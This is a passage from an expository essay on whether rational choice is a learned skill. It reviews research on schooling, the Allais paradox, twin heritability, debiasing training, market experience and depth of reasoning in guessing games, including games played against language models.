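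The timing also differed. In Malawi, the researchers tested the girls after four years, when many had only recently left school. The English participants had left school about four decades before they were tested, and those who left at 15 may have learned whatever they missed through years of earning, shopping and saving. If so, consistency is partly a learned skill, but people can also learn it outside school.

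An extra year of school may also do more for people who have had little education. In Malawi in 2015–16, only 21.4% of women aged 20–24 had any secondary education. In England, the reform added a year for teenagers who had already spent about ten years at school and mostly wanted to leave. Researchers disagree about how much the extra year helped them. According to the Cato Institute article, this reform and two earlier ones raised incomes little or not at all, contrary to what Banks and colleagues found. Clark and Cummins note that studies of compulsory schooling have had conflicting results for other outcomes too. If the pupils learned little in the extra year, there is no reason to expect it to have improved their choices.

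The two studies are compatible with a small benefit from schooling that is largest for people who have had the least of it. If the result for ninth graders was due to chance, the studies are also compatible with no benefit. Neither study compares people who went to school with people who never did, so we can't infer from them how consistent adults would be without any schooling.

### The Allais problem

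Researchers in Japan gave twins a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais to find out whether heredity affects how people choose. The puzzle tests the independence condition, which expected utility theory requires but the shopping test does not. In the puzzle, a lottery has 100 tickets and prizes in millions of dollars, and a person chooses first between A and B and then between C and D.

| Option | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
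|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most people choose A over B, because A guarantees a million, and then choose D over C, because D's prize is much larger and its chance of winning is only slightly lower, at 10% rather than 11%. But the last 89 tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer either option in a pair. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who chooses A over B should therefore choose C over D.

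Algebra also shows that no utilities can produce both preferences, A over B and D over C. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, a million a utility of 1, and five million a utility of *v*. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*v*, so *v* must be less than 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10*v* > 0.11, so *v* must be more than 1.1.

In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015) gave the problem to 1,199 Japanese twins aged 20–47, with imaginary prizes in yen.

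| Choices | Share of twins | Compatible with expected utility theory? |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 49% | No |
| B and D | 26% | Yes, if *v* is more than 1.1 |
| A and C | 18% | Yes, if *v* is less than 1.1 |
| B and C | 6% | No |

More than half of the twins violated the theory. Choosing A and C is as compatible with the theory as choosing B and D, because A and C are the right choices for someone who values five million hardly more than one million. Shikishima and colleagues, however, treat B and D as the pair that accords with the theory, and describe people who chose A and C as preferring certainty.

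Some theorists defend the popular choices by pointing out that a person who gives up a certain million and wins nothing will bitterly regret it. She has less to regret if she picks D and loses, since she would probably have won nothing with C either. If regret counts as part of the outcome, she may be maximising expected utility after all. Like Broome's holiday example, this defence redescribes the options, but regret is at least something a reasonable person might want to avoid.

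It is unclear how education relates to these answers. Shikishima and colleagues cite a study of a representative Dutch sample in which better-educated people violated the theory less often than others when the prizes were one euro and five euros, but just as often when the prizes were in the millions. Perhaps education helps people calculate but does not stop them from wanting a guaranteed fortune.

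### What the twin studies found

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers attribute the additional similarity to genes. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for. The standard estimate is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins.

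For choosing both B and D, the correlation was 0.35 for identical twins and 0.18 for fraternal twins, so this method gives a heritability of 2 × (0.35 − 0.18) = 0.34. Shikishima and colleagues fitted a statistical model and estimated 36% for B and D and 23% for A and D. In both cases, the best model attributed the rest of the variation to measurement error and experiences that twins do not share, and none to their shared upbringing.

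The evidence for genes over upbringing is weaker than these figures suggest. The study had only 143 pairs of fraternal twins, compared with 376 identical pairs. A model with shared upbringing and no genetic influence fitted slightly worse than the researchers' preferred model, but the data did not rule it out. The data did rule out a model in which neither genes nor upbringing mattered.

The 36% estimate is also doubtful as a measure of rationality. People who choose B and D are as coherent as people who choose A and C, and differ from them only in how much they value the larger prize. Some of the heritability may therefore reflect a taste for risk, which other twin studies that Shikishima and colleagues cite have found to be partly heritable.

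They also found that the twins who chose B and D had higher IQ scores than those who chose A and C or B and C, and that the same genetic differences partly accounted for both intelligence and the choice of B and D. But the twins who made the popular choices, A and D, did not score significantly lower than those who chose B and D, so violating expected utility theory in this way is not a sign of low intelligence.

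In *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, the psychologist Timothy Bates gave Australian twins a different test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is a set of puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem. PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* reports that genes strongly influenced both intelligence and success on the puzzles, and that adding a separate factor for rationality did not help explain the results. Bates told PsyPost that he considers the test a very good short IQ test.

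His result supports Ritchie's side of the dispute over whether intelligence tests miss rationality, but only for this kind of puzzle. Welsh's *What is the CRT?* describes a growing consensus that the test mostly measures numerical and other cognitive abilities. The puzzles have correct answers that don't depend on what a person wants, so someone could solve them all and still have circular preferences among holidays, or get them all wrong and still make perfectly consistent choices when buying fruit.

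### Heritability and learning

A heritable ability can still be a learned skill. Heritability concerns only the differences between people in a particular population, not how each of them came to have the ability.

Suppose the variance in a country's reading ability is 10, of which 4 comes from genetic differences and 6 from differences in schooling, so heritability is 40%. If the government then gives every child the same schooling, only the genetic variance of 4 remains and heritability rises to 100%, even though every child still learned to read at school. Conversely, having two legs is about as natural as a trait can be, but its heritability is low because most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness.

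Genes may influence people's choices through learning. Shikishima and colleagues point out that people with genes for high intelligence tend to get more education, which gives them more opportunity to learn expected utility theory. Twin researchers would count the resulting difference as genetic, even though it would disappear if nobody taught the theory.

High heritability counts against some versions of the skill view. If people differed in rationality only because some had better training, and that training had nothing to do with their genes, identical twins would be no more alike than fraternal ones. The twin studies make that version unlikely, but they don't test whether someone with no practice or teaching would choose well.

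### How reliably the scores measure a person

Researchers looking for the causes of a person's consistency score usually assume that it is a stable trait. Nitsch and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the same people more than once. They recruited 148 adults online and asked them to make 40 hypothetical decisions about how much money to share with their best friend. Giving up a dollar sometimes gave the friend more than a dollar and sometimes less. The participants made the 40 decisions with each of three displays (a diagram, a slider and a list of options), and then went through all three again.

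Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. By the convention Nitsch and colleagues used, a reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and higher values are good or excellent. When people repeated the task with the same display, the reliability of Afriat's score was between 0.43 and 0.52. Across displays it was about 0.4, so someone who was unusually consistent with the diagram might be only average with the slider. When 97 of the participants came back about five months later, the reliability over that interval was 0.51, so the differences between people seem to be small but lasting.

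Nitsch and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the Dutch panel. They scored two halves of each person's choices separately and found a reliability of 0.50. A score based on all 25 choices should be more reliable, at about 0.67 by the standard formula for lengthening a test (2 × 0.50 ÷ 1.50), but this is still below the usual standard for judging individuals. Zorowitz and Niv (2026), in *Improving the reliability of cognitive task measures*, note that many recent studies in psychology have found poor reliability in tasks used to compare individuals.

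Low reliability affects the earlier findings in different ways. In a randomised trial, random measurement errors should be about equally common in both groups, so they make a difference in averages harder to detect but do not create one. Low reliability therefore gives no reason to doubt the Malawi result beyond its statistical uncertainty, and it could help explain the lack of an effect in England. It also shrinks correlations. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 between consistency and some other trait would appear as about 0.21 (0.30 × √0.5). The true correlation between consistency and wealth may therefore be stronger than the measured one.

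A measure can be unreliable because it contains a lot of error or because people hardly differ. If the real differences between people and the errors each have a variance of 1, the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the variance of the real differences is 4 instead, reliability rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. Nitsch and colleagues think their scores were unreliable mainly because most people were similarly consistent. In tests with at least 20 choices, each person's scores varied relatively little from one occasion to the next.

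They also let participants review and change some of their choices. Consistency did not improve, which is some evidence that such violations are not just slips, since people should have corrected slips. This evidence is not decisive, because an earlier experiment by other researchers found that revising choices did make people more consistent, and the effect may depend on how the choices appear on the screen.

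Repeating the task helped the group of 148, whose scores rose by an average of 3.7 points between the first measurement and the second. That is slightly more than the gain from school support in Malawi, though the participants and tasks were too different to compare the two gains directly. If one repetition can raise scores that much, the scores must partly measure familiarity with the task.

Participants' descriptions of their strategies may explain why they were so alike. Of the 148, 63 said they tried to divide the money fairly and 43 said they tried to make the total as large as possible. Following either rule exactly produces a perfect score. For example, if a person always gives her friend as much as she keeps, her choices will fit a utility function even if she never considers any other way of dividing the money.

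## Whether training and experience improve choice, and how far the gains transfer

People who raise their consistency scores by repeating a task may have improved only at that task. To find out whether they now choose better in general, researchers have to look for transfer, the use of something learned in one kind of task in a different kind. Plato expected a lot of transfer. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* quotes his claim that some training in arithmetic makes even dull people much quicker. Psychologists of the early twentieth century disagreed, and as late as 1980 the cognitive scientist Allen Newell described learned problem-solving skills as generally specific to the task.

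Anything that makes people more rational should improve their choices everywhere if rational choice is a general trait. If it is a collection of narrow skills, a lesson should help only with problems close to those it covers. Nisbett holds a third view, that people already have rough versions of some very general rules, and that teaching can improve these rules and get people to use them on problems of all kinds.

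### Teaching people to ignore sunk costs

Suppose a woman has paid 40 for a basketball ticket. On the day of the game the star player is out and it is snowing, so she expects going to be worth −5 to her and staying at home to be worth 0. Compared with before she bought the ticket, she will be 45 worse off if she goes and 40 worse off if she stays at home. She has lost the 40 either way, so it gives her no reason to go. Someone who goes anyway, to avoid wasting the ticket, is honouring a sunk cost.

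Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, randomly assigned students without economic training to receive instruction in rules like this one. According to Nisbett, the sessions lasted less than an hour. Two weeks later they telephoned the students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions unlike those in the training. Trained students followed the rules more often than untrained students.

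Disguising the purpose of the call makes this a good test, because nothing about the call reminded the students of the lesson. But the students were only answering questions, and it is easier to say you would walk out of a bad film than to do it.

Longer training in economics has had mixed results. Economists at the University of Michigan applied the rules much more often than biologists and humanities professors did, but undergraduates who had taken a single economics course did no better than those who had taken none. People's everyday decisions may improve more from an hour of practice on such decisions than from a course about firms and markets.

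Nisbett also reports that professors who regularly used the rules had higher salaries, and that students who used them tended to get better grades than their admission test scores predicted. These correlations don't show that using the rules helped, because conscientious people might both work harder and think more carefully about their choices.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) had similar success with statistics. They taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and this changed how people reasoned about many subjects. In one of Nisbett's examples, a student must choose between a college that his friends there like and one he enjoyed visiting for a day. Most people without statistical training tell him to choose the one he enjoyed, although his friends have seen much more of their colleges than he has.

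### A semester of practice

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a study of 397 American undergraduates, of whom 113 took a semester of critical thinking and 284 took other philosophy courses. The critical thinking teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. In one, a person who can take any one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5, and keeps it without looking inside the others. Students readily agreed that this was a mistake and committed to the rule of comparing an option with its alternatives. For the rest of the semester, they practised on cases where the rule was harder to spot. When they failed to spot it, the teacher asked whether the case was like the envelopes.

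At the start and end of the semester, students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 for no reason to 7 for a very strong reason. A sunk cost should get a 1. The trained students' average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other students' stayed at about 5.5. This is a difference of two standard deviations. Bishop and colleagues estimate that successful training usually produces an improvement of about half a standard deviation, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 69% of untrained people.

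Sixteen months later, 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others answered new questions. Much of the difference between the groups remained, with the trained students rating sunk-cost arguments 1.86 on average and the others 4.17. The trained students' ratings of good arguments had changed little, so they had not simply become suspicious of every argument.

These results are impressive, but students had chosen their own courses, and fewer than a quarter of them answered the last survey. The new questions also had the same format as the old ones, which might have reminded students of what they had learned. Correct answers also don't show that students would apply the lesson in their own lives, for example by walking out of a bad film they had paid for.

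Students accepted the rules in easy cases but could not yet recognise when a rule applied to a harder one. That ability improved with practice, as we would expect of a skill. A defender of natural rationality could say that accepting the rules in easy cases shows the students were competent all along, and that practice improved only their performance. But recognising when a rule applies is a large part of what it takes to use it.

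### An hour with a computer game

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a single training session rather than a semester of teaching. They randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh either to watch a 30-minute video about three biases or to play a detective game about the same biases for about an hour. The first experiment included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The second included anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first number or fact one considers. In the two experiments, 243 and 238 people completed the session, and about four-fifths of them took another test online after 8 or 12 weeks.

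| Reduction in bias | First experiment, immediately | After 8 weeks | Second experiment, immediately | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 46% | 35% | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 20% | 26% | 19% |

There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement might have come from taking similar tests more than once. That can't explain why the game worked better than the video, since both groups took the same tests. Morewedge and colleagues suspect that the game worked better because it included feedback and practice, but it also lasted twice as long and taught additional rules.

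People who had just watched the video were better than the players at identifying biases, but they committed more of them. We would expect this if avoiding a bias is a skill that requires practice as well as knowledge.

The first experiment also tested transfer. The game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the researchers measured six. Eight weeks later, players were still less prone to the three forms they had not practised, by 0.65 standard deviations. The improvement therefore extended beyond the exercises, but the players were answering questionnaires from the people who had trained them. Most of the questions were about judging evidence, which affects an agent's beliefs more directly than her preferences.

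### The racing case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, gave the same game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. In one of their ordinary classes, the students also had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race on a cold day. They had one graph of the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed and another of the temperatures at which they had not. The failures alone showed no clear pattern, but the two graphs together showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected.

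Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to race (13.4 ÷ 72.2). The abstract of the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, also gives 19%, but the accepted manuscript gives 29%. Based on these shares, the game changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still chose to race.

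The students had signed up for their own training sessions, so they were not randomly assigned, and those who played before the case scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Sellier and colleagues still found an effect after allowing for this. They also found one among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. Half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who had not yet played.

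The duration of the effect is less clear. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That is 9 percentage points below the rate among untrained students, but the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these students and those who had played more recently, but the sample was too small to rule out that the effect had faded.

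A more serious problem is that withdrawing was both the correct choice and the cautious one, so the game may have taught students to weigh evidence better or just made them wary. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions and that this lower confidence did not explain the effect. That does not rule out wariness, because a student can be confident in a cautious choice. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would be a better test.

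### Training forecasters

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers randomly assigned some of the volunteers to a tutorial in probability, which taught them, for example, to start a forecast from how often similar events had happened.

In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control group in each of the study's four years. The Brier score is a measure of accuracy based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

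The improvement is small, but this is some of the best evidence that brief training can work outside a classroom. Over many months, the forecasters faced hundreds of new questions whose answers nobody could yet know. The conditions were also good for learning, because the questions had definite answers and the forecasters eventually found out how they had done. Practice improved accuracy too. But both the tutorial and the tournaments were about estimating probabilities, so the tournaments tested the training on new subjects but not on a new kind of task.

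### Results across many trials

Published studies can easily overstate how well training works, because researchers are more likely to publish successes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured how often students showed biases, the average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones.

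Even this may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues found signs of publication bias and judged every trial to have a high or unclear risk of bias. They also say it is still uncertain whether the improvements extend beyond the classroom. According to the University of Queensland (2025), training on a range of biases helped most, which fits the idea that people transfer a lesson better after practising it in several forms.

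### Traders and the endowment effect

People also learn from buying and selling, without being taught. Many people seem to value a thing more because they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List studied this effect at a sports card show. He randomly gave each person one of two pieces of sports memorabilia and offered to exchange it for the other.

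If people are given one of two items at random and offered a swap for the other, about half should accept if ownership makes no difference, whatever their tastes. For example, if 70% of people prefer item A, then 30% of those who receive A will want to swap, as will 70% of those who receive B, which makes 50% overall. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with only about 23% of ordinary collectors, although collectors who traded often behaved more like the dealers.

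Dealers may swap readily because they have learned to, or because people who swap readily become dealers. List later gave randomly chosen people trading experience and reported that it reduced their reluctance to swap. In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), he tested transfer by offering people at a card show mugs and chocolate bars instead of memorabilia. Experienced traders again showed little or no endowment effect, so their experience with cards seems to have affected how they treated quite different goods.

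Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard offer another explanation of what traders learn. In a 2010 experiment, they made some participants exchange goods in practice rounds and left others free to refuse. Afterwards, those forced to trade swapped freely, while the others still tended to keep what they had. Engelmann and Hollard concluded that people avoid trading because they are unsure how a trade will turn out, and that practice removes this worry. If so, experienced traders may have learned that trading is safe without becoming better at judging what things are worth to them.

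Experience also doesn't always remove the effect. In *Endowment Effects in the Field* (2018), Santosh Anagol and colleagues studied Indian companies that allotted shares by lottery because investors applied for more shares than were available. They report that winners were much more likely than losers to hold the shares months later, although winners could have sold them and losers could have bought them on the market. The difference was smaller among more experienced investors but persisted even among very experienced ones.

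The endowment effect may not be natural. Coren Apicella and colleagues (2014) offered similar swaps to the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Those in remote camps exchanged their items about half the time, as if ownership made no difference, while those with more contact with markets and tourists did so only about a quarter of the time. The two groups may differ in other ways, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone starts with the effect and loses it through contact with markets, and some people may acquire it through that contact.

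### Trading against people's preference reversals

People should learn consistency well from a money pump, because they lose money as soon as they are inconsistent. Suppose a woman can choose between a safe bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 and a long shot with a 20% chance of winning 50. Many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. If she chooses the safe bet but prices it at 8 and the long shot at 12, and will buy or sell at those prices, a trader can exploit her.

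| Trade | Money | What she holds |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the long shot | Pays 12 | Long shot |
| She swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers | None | Safe bet |
| She sells the safe bet | Receives 8 | Nothing |

She has lost 4 without playing either bet. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with people in this way, the reversals largely disappeared within a few rounds. In an earlier experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, such trading made reversals smaller but not less frequent.

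The people who stopped losing money had not necessarily learned to choose better. The woman could protect herself by lowering her price for the long shot to 8, which would be an improvement if she really does prefer the safe bet. But she could also refuse to trade, or start choosing the long shot, which would be a mistake if the safe bet suited her better. Chu and Chu tested people on the same kind of bets that had just cost them money, so their result can't show whether anyone had become more coherent in general.

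In later experiments, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren had people make choices in two settings at once and exploited reversals in only one. In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), they report that reversals also declined in the other setting, even when it involved hypothetical choices about wildlife. The improvement carried over between settings, though over a short time and to the same kind of inconsistency.

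*Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies—and Creates New Ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports that after repeated auctions, people stopped pricing long shots too high relative to their choices, but some began pricing them too low. They may have learned to distrust long shots after losing money on them, rather than learned to keep their prices and choices consistent.

### Where the gains stop

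Some gains do carry over to new problems. Larrick and colleagues' students used the rules on new questions, and card traders were willing to exchange mugs. These results don't fit the narrowest version of the skill view, on which a lesson about basketball tickets would help only with tickets. But competence in one area often fails to carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge, and that physicians are as easily influenced as patients by whether a treatment is described in terms of survival or death.

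The content of the training also matters. Nisbett and his colleagues compared graduate students on everyday problems about evidence, such as whether a slimming programme works if we know only about the members who stayed. Two years of psychology improved their answers greatly and two of medicine somewhat, but chemistry and law made no difference. A course in formal logic did not help undergraduates with everyday conditional reasoning either. This suggests that hard study does not strengthen reasoning in general, since all of these subjects are demanding and only some helped.

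Nisbett's explanation is that people already have an intuitive grasp of statistics that teaching can build on, whereas much of formal logic is artificial. This fits the evidence better than the view that rationality is either a general trait or a set of skills tied to particular subjects. A person can learn a rule and apply it to many kinds of problems if she recognises when it is relevant, but learning one rule doesn't seem to teach her the others.

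There is too little evidence to say how far the gains from training transfer. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only about a dozen suitable studies of whether the effects of training against biases last or transfer, and just one tested transfer. None of the training experiments described here tested whether people who had learned to ignore sunk costs or avoid confirmation bias also had fewer circular preferences or gave more consistent answers to the Allais problem. Nor did any of them follow people until they made a decision such as choosing a career, where better choices would matter most and people can learn the least from experience.

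## How far people reason about each other, and whether experts do better

Most of the training studies dealt with judging evidence or with decisions that don't depend on what other people do, such as whether to walk out of a bad film. In a game, a player can compare her options perfectly and still lose because she has misjudged her opponents.

### The guessing game

Economists often study this kind of foresight with a guessing game. Each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher than that. If all players realise this, the average can't be above 67, so the target can't be above 44. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and eventually 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

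Level-*k* reasoning describes players who stop after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't consider the others and picks a number at random, so her guess is 50 on average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of it, 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33, so she guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round the average guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth of players seemed to reason further.

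A player who knew the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24, so a guess of 0 is as far off as a guess of 48, while a level-2 player misses by only 2. The equilibrium player follows the argument correctly but wrongly assumes that everybody else has too. Choosing well in this game requires a correct view of how other people reason, which even the person who reasons furthest may lack.

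Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every round. Guesses fell quickly. In one group, the median went from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. Nagel found that people mostly weren't learning to reason more deeply. The most common guess stayed about two steps below the previous round's average. Two steps down from an average of 36 is 16, and two steps down from 20 is 9, so guesses can approach 0 even if nobody reasons more deeply than before.

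She suggests that players followed a simpler rule. If their last guess was too high, they next guess further below the previous average, and if it was too low, they guess less far below it. About 73% of the changes by players who had not just won fitted this rule. People can therefore get close to equilibrium without working it out, as the chimpanzees may have done by reacting to their opponents' recent choices.

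### Opponents who differ

The level-k model oddly implies that players' expectations get worse as they think harder. A level-5 player expects everybody to guess 10, and is further from the truth than a level-2 player. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) avoids this by letting players expect a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths. Each player believes that nobody else reasons as far as she does, but knows the relative numbers of people who take each smaller number of steps. The share of players who take *k* steps is *e*^(−τ)τ*ᵏ*/*k*!, where τ is the average number of steps.

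If players take 1.5 steps on average, a two-step player expects zero-step and one-step opponents in a ratio of 2 to 3. She therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 27.

| Steps of reasoning | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model | Share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33% |
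| 2 | 22 | 27 | 25% |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 13% |
| 4 or more | 10 or less | About 23 | 7% |

If people behave as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts, the average guess is about 33.5, the winning number is about 22, and the players who think hardest guess it almost exactly.

Camerer and colleagues report that a model in which people take an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits first attempts at many different games, and predicts them much better than equilibrium does in most of the sets of games they tested. For the guessing game, they chose the number of steps that would reproduce each group's average guess, so matching those averages is not evidence for the model. Two other results are better evidence: the model also came fairly close to the spread of the guesses, and estimates from some sets of games predicted behaviour in others.

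The model also explains why people sometimes reach equilibrium at once. In one game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, and the number who enter is close to capacity even the first time they play. Players who think further can enter when they expect too few others to enter and stay out when they expect too many, so the total can come close to capacity without anyone working out the equilibrium.

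Camerer and colleagues collected guesses from very different groups, including some whose work should have prepared them for the game.

| Group | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 25.3 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 24.7 |
| American high-school pupils | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| People with economics PhDs | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 |

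Game theorists' lower guesses don't show that they play better than chief executives, because the best guess depends on what the other players choose. The rules make every group's average one and a half times its winning number. Game theorists guess lower partly because they are playing against each other. Among the chief executives, a guess of 19 would miss the winning number by 6, while the economists' average of 27 would miss it by 2. To find out whether experts are better at this game, we would need to see whether they adjust their guesses to suit their opponents.

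Some shallow reasoning also comes just from lack of effort. In a version of the game with an equilibrium of 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 increased the average guess from 54.8 to 61.0.

### Limited ability or low expectations

Suppose Ann guesses 22. She may be unable to reason more than two steps, in which case she lacks a competence that game theorists assume she has. Or she may be able to reason all the way to 0 but expect everyone else to guess 33, in which case she may be playing very well.

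Low expectations of other players are a much weaker excuse for guessing above 0 when the game has only two players. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so a player who guesses 0 wins or ties whatever her opponent does. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 students played this game and a similar one that used half of the average. Only 6 students guessed 0 in both games, and another 10 guessed 0 in one.

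Most of the others could do the arithmetic. When the experimenters showed the students what eight opponents had chosen, 59 of the 72 found the best reply. A guess of 22 wins the two-player game if the opponent guesses higher, but it never does better than 0. The simplest explanation is that most students hadn't noticed that the lower number always wins, rather than that they doubted their opponents' reasoning.

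Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, separate a player's ability to reason from her expectations about her opponent. In their model, Ann keeps reasoning as long as another step is worth the effort, and the level where she stops is her limit. She then plays one level above what she expects from her opponent, Bob, unless that would exceed her limit. If her limit is 5 and she expects Bob to play at level 2, she plays at level 3. If she thinks Bob reasons further than she can, she plays at level 5, because she hasn't reasoned beyond that level.

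They tested this with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than her opponent gets another 20 tokens, and if they name the same number, each gets another 10. If Ann expects Bob to say 20, she should say 19, since this earns her 39 tokens and saying 20 would earn her only 30. If she expects 19, she should say 18, and so on down to 11. Each number below 20 therefore corresponds to a definite level, so that 17, for example, is level 3. (The equilibrium is unattractive, because two players who say 11 get 21 tokens each, while two who say 20 get 30.)

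The players were 120 students in Barcelona. The researchers sometimes told them whether their opponent studied science or humanities, or had scored high or low on a test of logical puzzles. The researchers also raised the bonus for undercutting from 20 tokens to 80 in some rounds. The students tended to name lower numbers when they considered their opponent more sophisticated, and when the bonus was larger. A person's level in a single game is a poor measure of her ability because it changes with the opponent and the stakes.

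The larger bonus went to both players, though, so Ann might have thought harder or might only have expected Bob to think harder. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, by Alaoui and Penta (2017), reports experiments that separate these possibilities. In some rounds, Ann played for the larger bonus against a number Bob had already chosen in a game with somebody else for the smaller bonus. Bob's situation had not changed, so if Ann named a lower number, she must have been thinking harder.

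In other rounds, the researchers taught Ann the logic of the game and then had her play against people who hadn't been taught it. If she already understood the game fully and played at level 3 only because she expected others to play at level 2, the lesson should not change her choice. If she names a lower number after the lesson, her limited understanding was probably holding her back before.

Alaoui and Penta conclude that ability limited how deeply a large fraction of students reasoned when they faced opponents they considered stronger. Many students also took account of how much their opponents had to gain from thinking. The lesson is an imperfect test, because people who have just understood something may overestimate how many others understand it. Ann might then name a lower number because the lesson changed what she expects of others. But changed expectations can't be the whole explanation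 for students who already considered their opponents stronger, since on this model those students were already reasoning as deeply as they could.

Amanda Friedenberg, Willemien Kets and Terri Kneeland take a different approach, using data from an experiment in Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015). Four players form a chain in which Ann's payoff depends on what Bob does, Bob's on what Carol does, and Carol's on what Dan does. Dan has one option that is best for him whatever anyone else does. If the experimenter changes Dan's payoffs so that a different option is best, Dan should switch to it. Carol should respond if she expects Dan to be rational, Bob if he expects Carol to reason this way, and Ann only if she expects Bob to reason this way about Carol. Kneeland estimated that 93% of people were rational in Dan's position, but only 71% reasoned well enough for Carol's,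 44% for Bob's and 22% for Ann's.

According to Alaoui and Penta, Friedenberg and her colleagues count a person as having thought about a change in payoffs if she reacts to it in any way, even irrationally. By this measure, people had often thought further along the chain than the level of rationality in their choices required. Someone in Ann's position may notice that Dan's incentives have changed and realise that this could affect her, but not trust Bob and Carol to respond sensibly. But a reaction that fits no theory may be a careless mistake, so the measure could overstate how far people think.

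The evidence therefore supports both explanations of shallow play. Low expectations of opponents can't explain why so few students guessed 0 in the two-player game. People also changed their level of reasoning when they learned who their opponent was, which limited ability can't explain.

### Guessing against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes also studied what people expect from language models as opponents. Their 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The number of students who guessed 0 rose from 3 to 11.

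Of these 11 students, 6 said the models could reason their way to 0. Another 4 expected the models to cooperate, with everyone guessing 0 and sharing the prize. Expecting cooperation is a strange reason for choosing 0, since all three players would also share the prize if they agreed on any other number.

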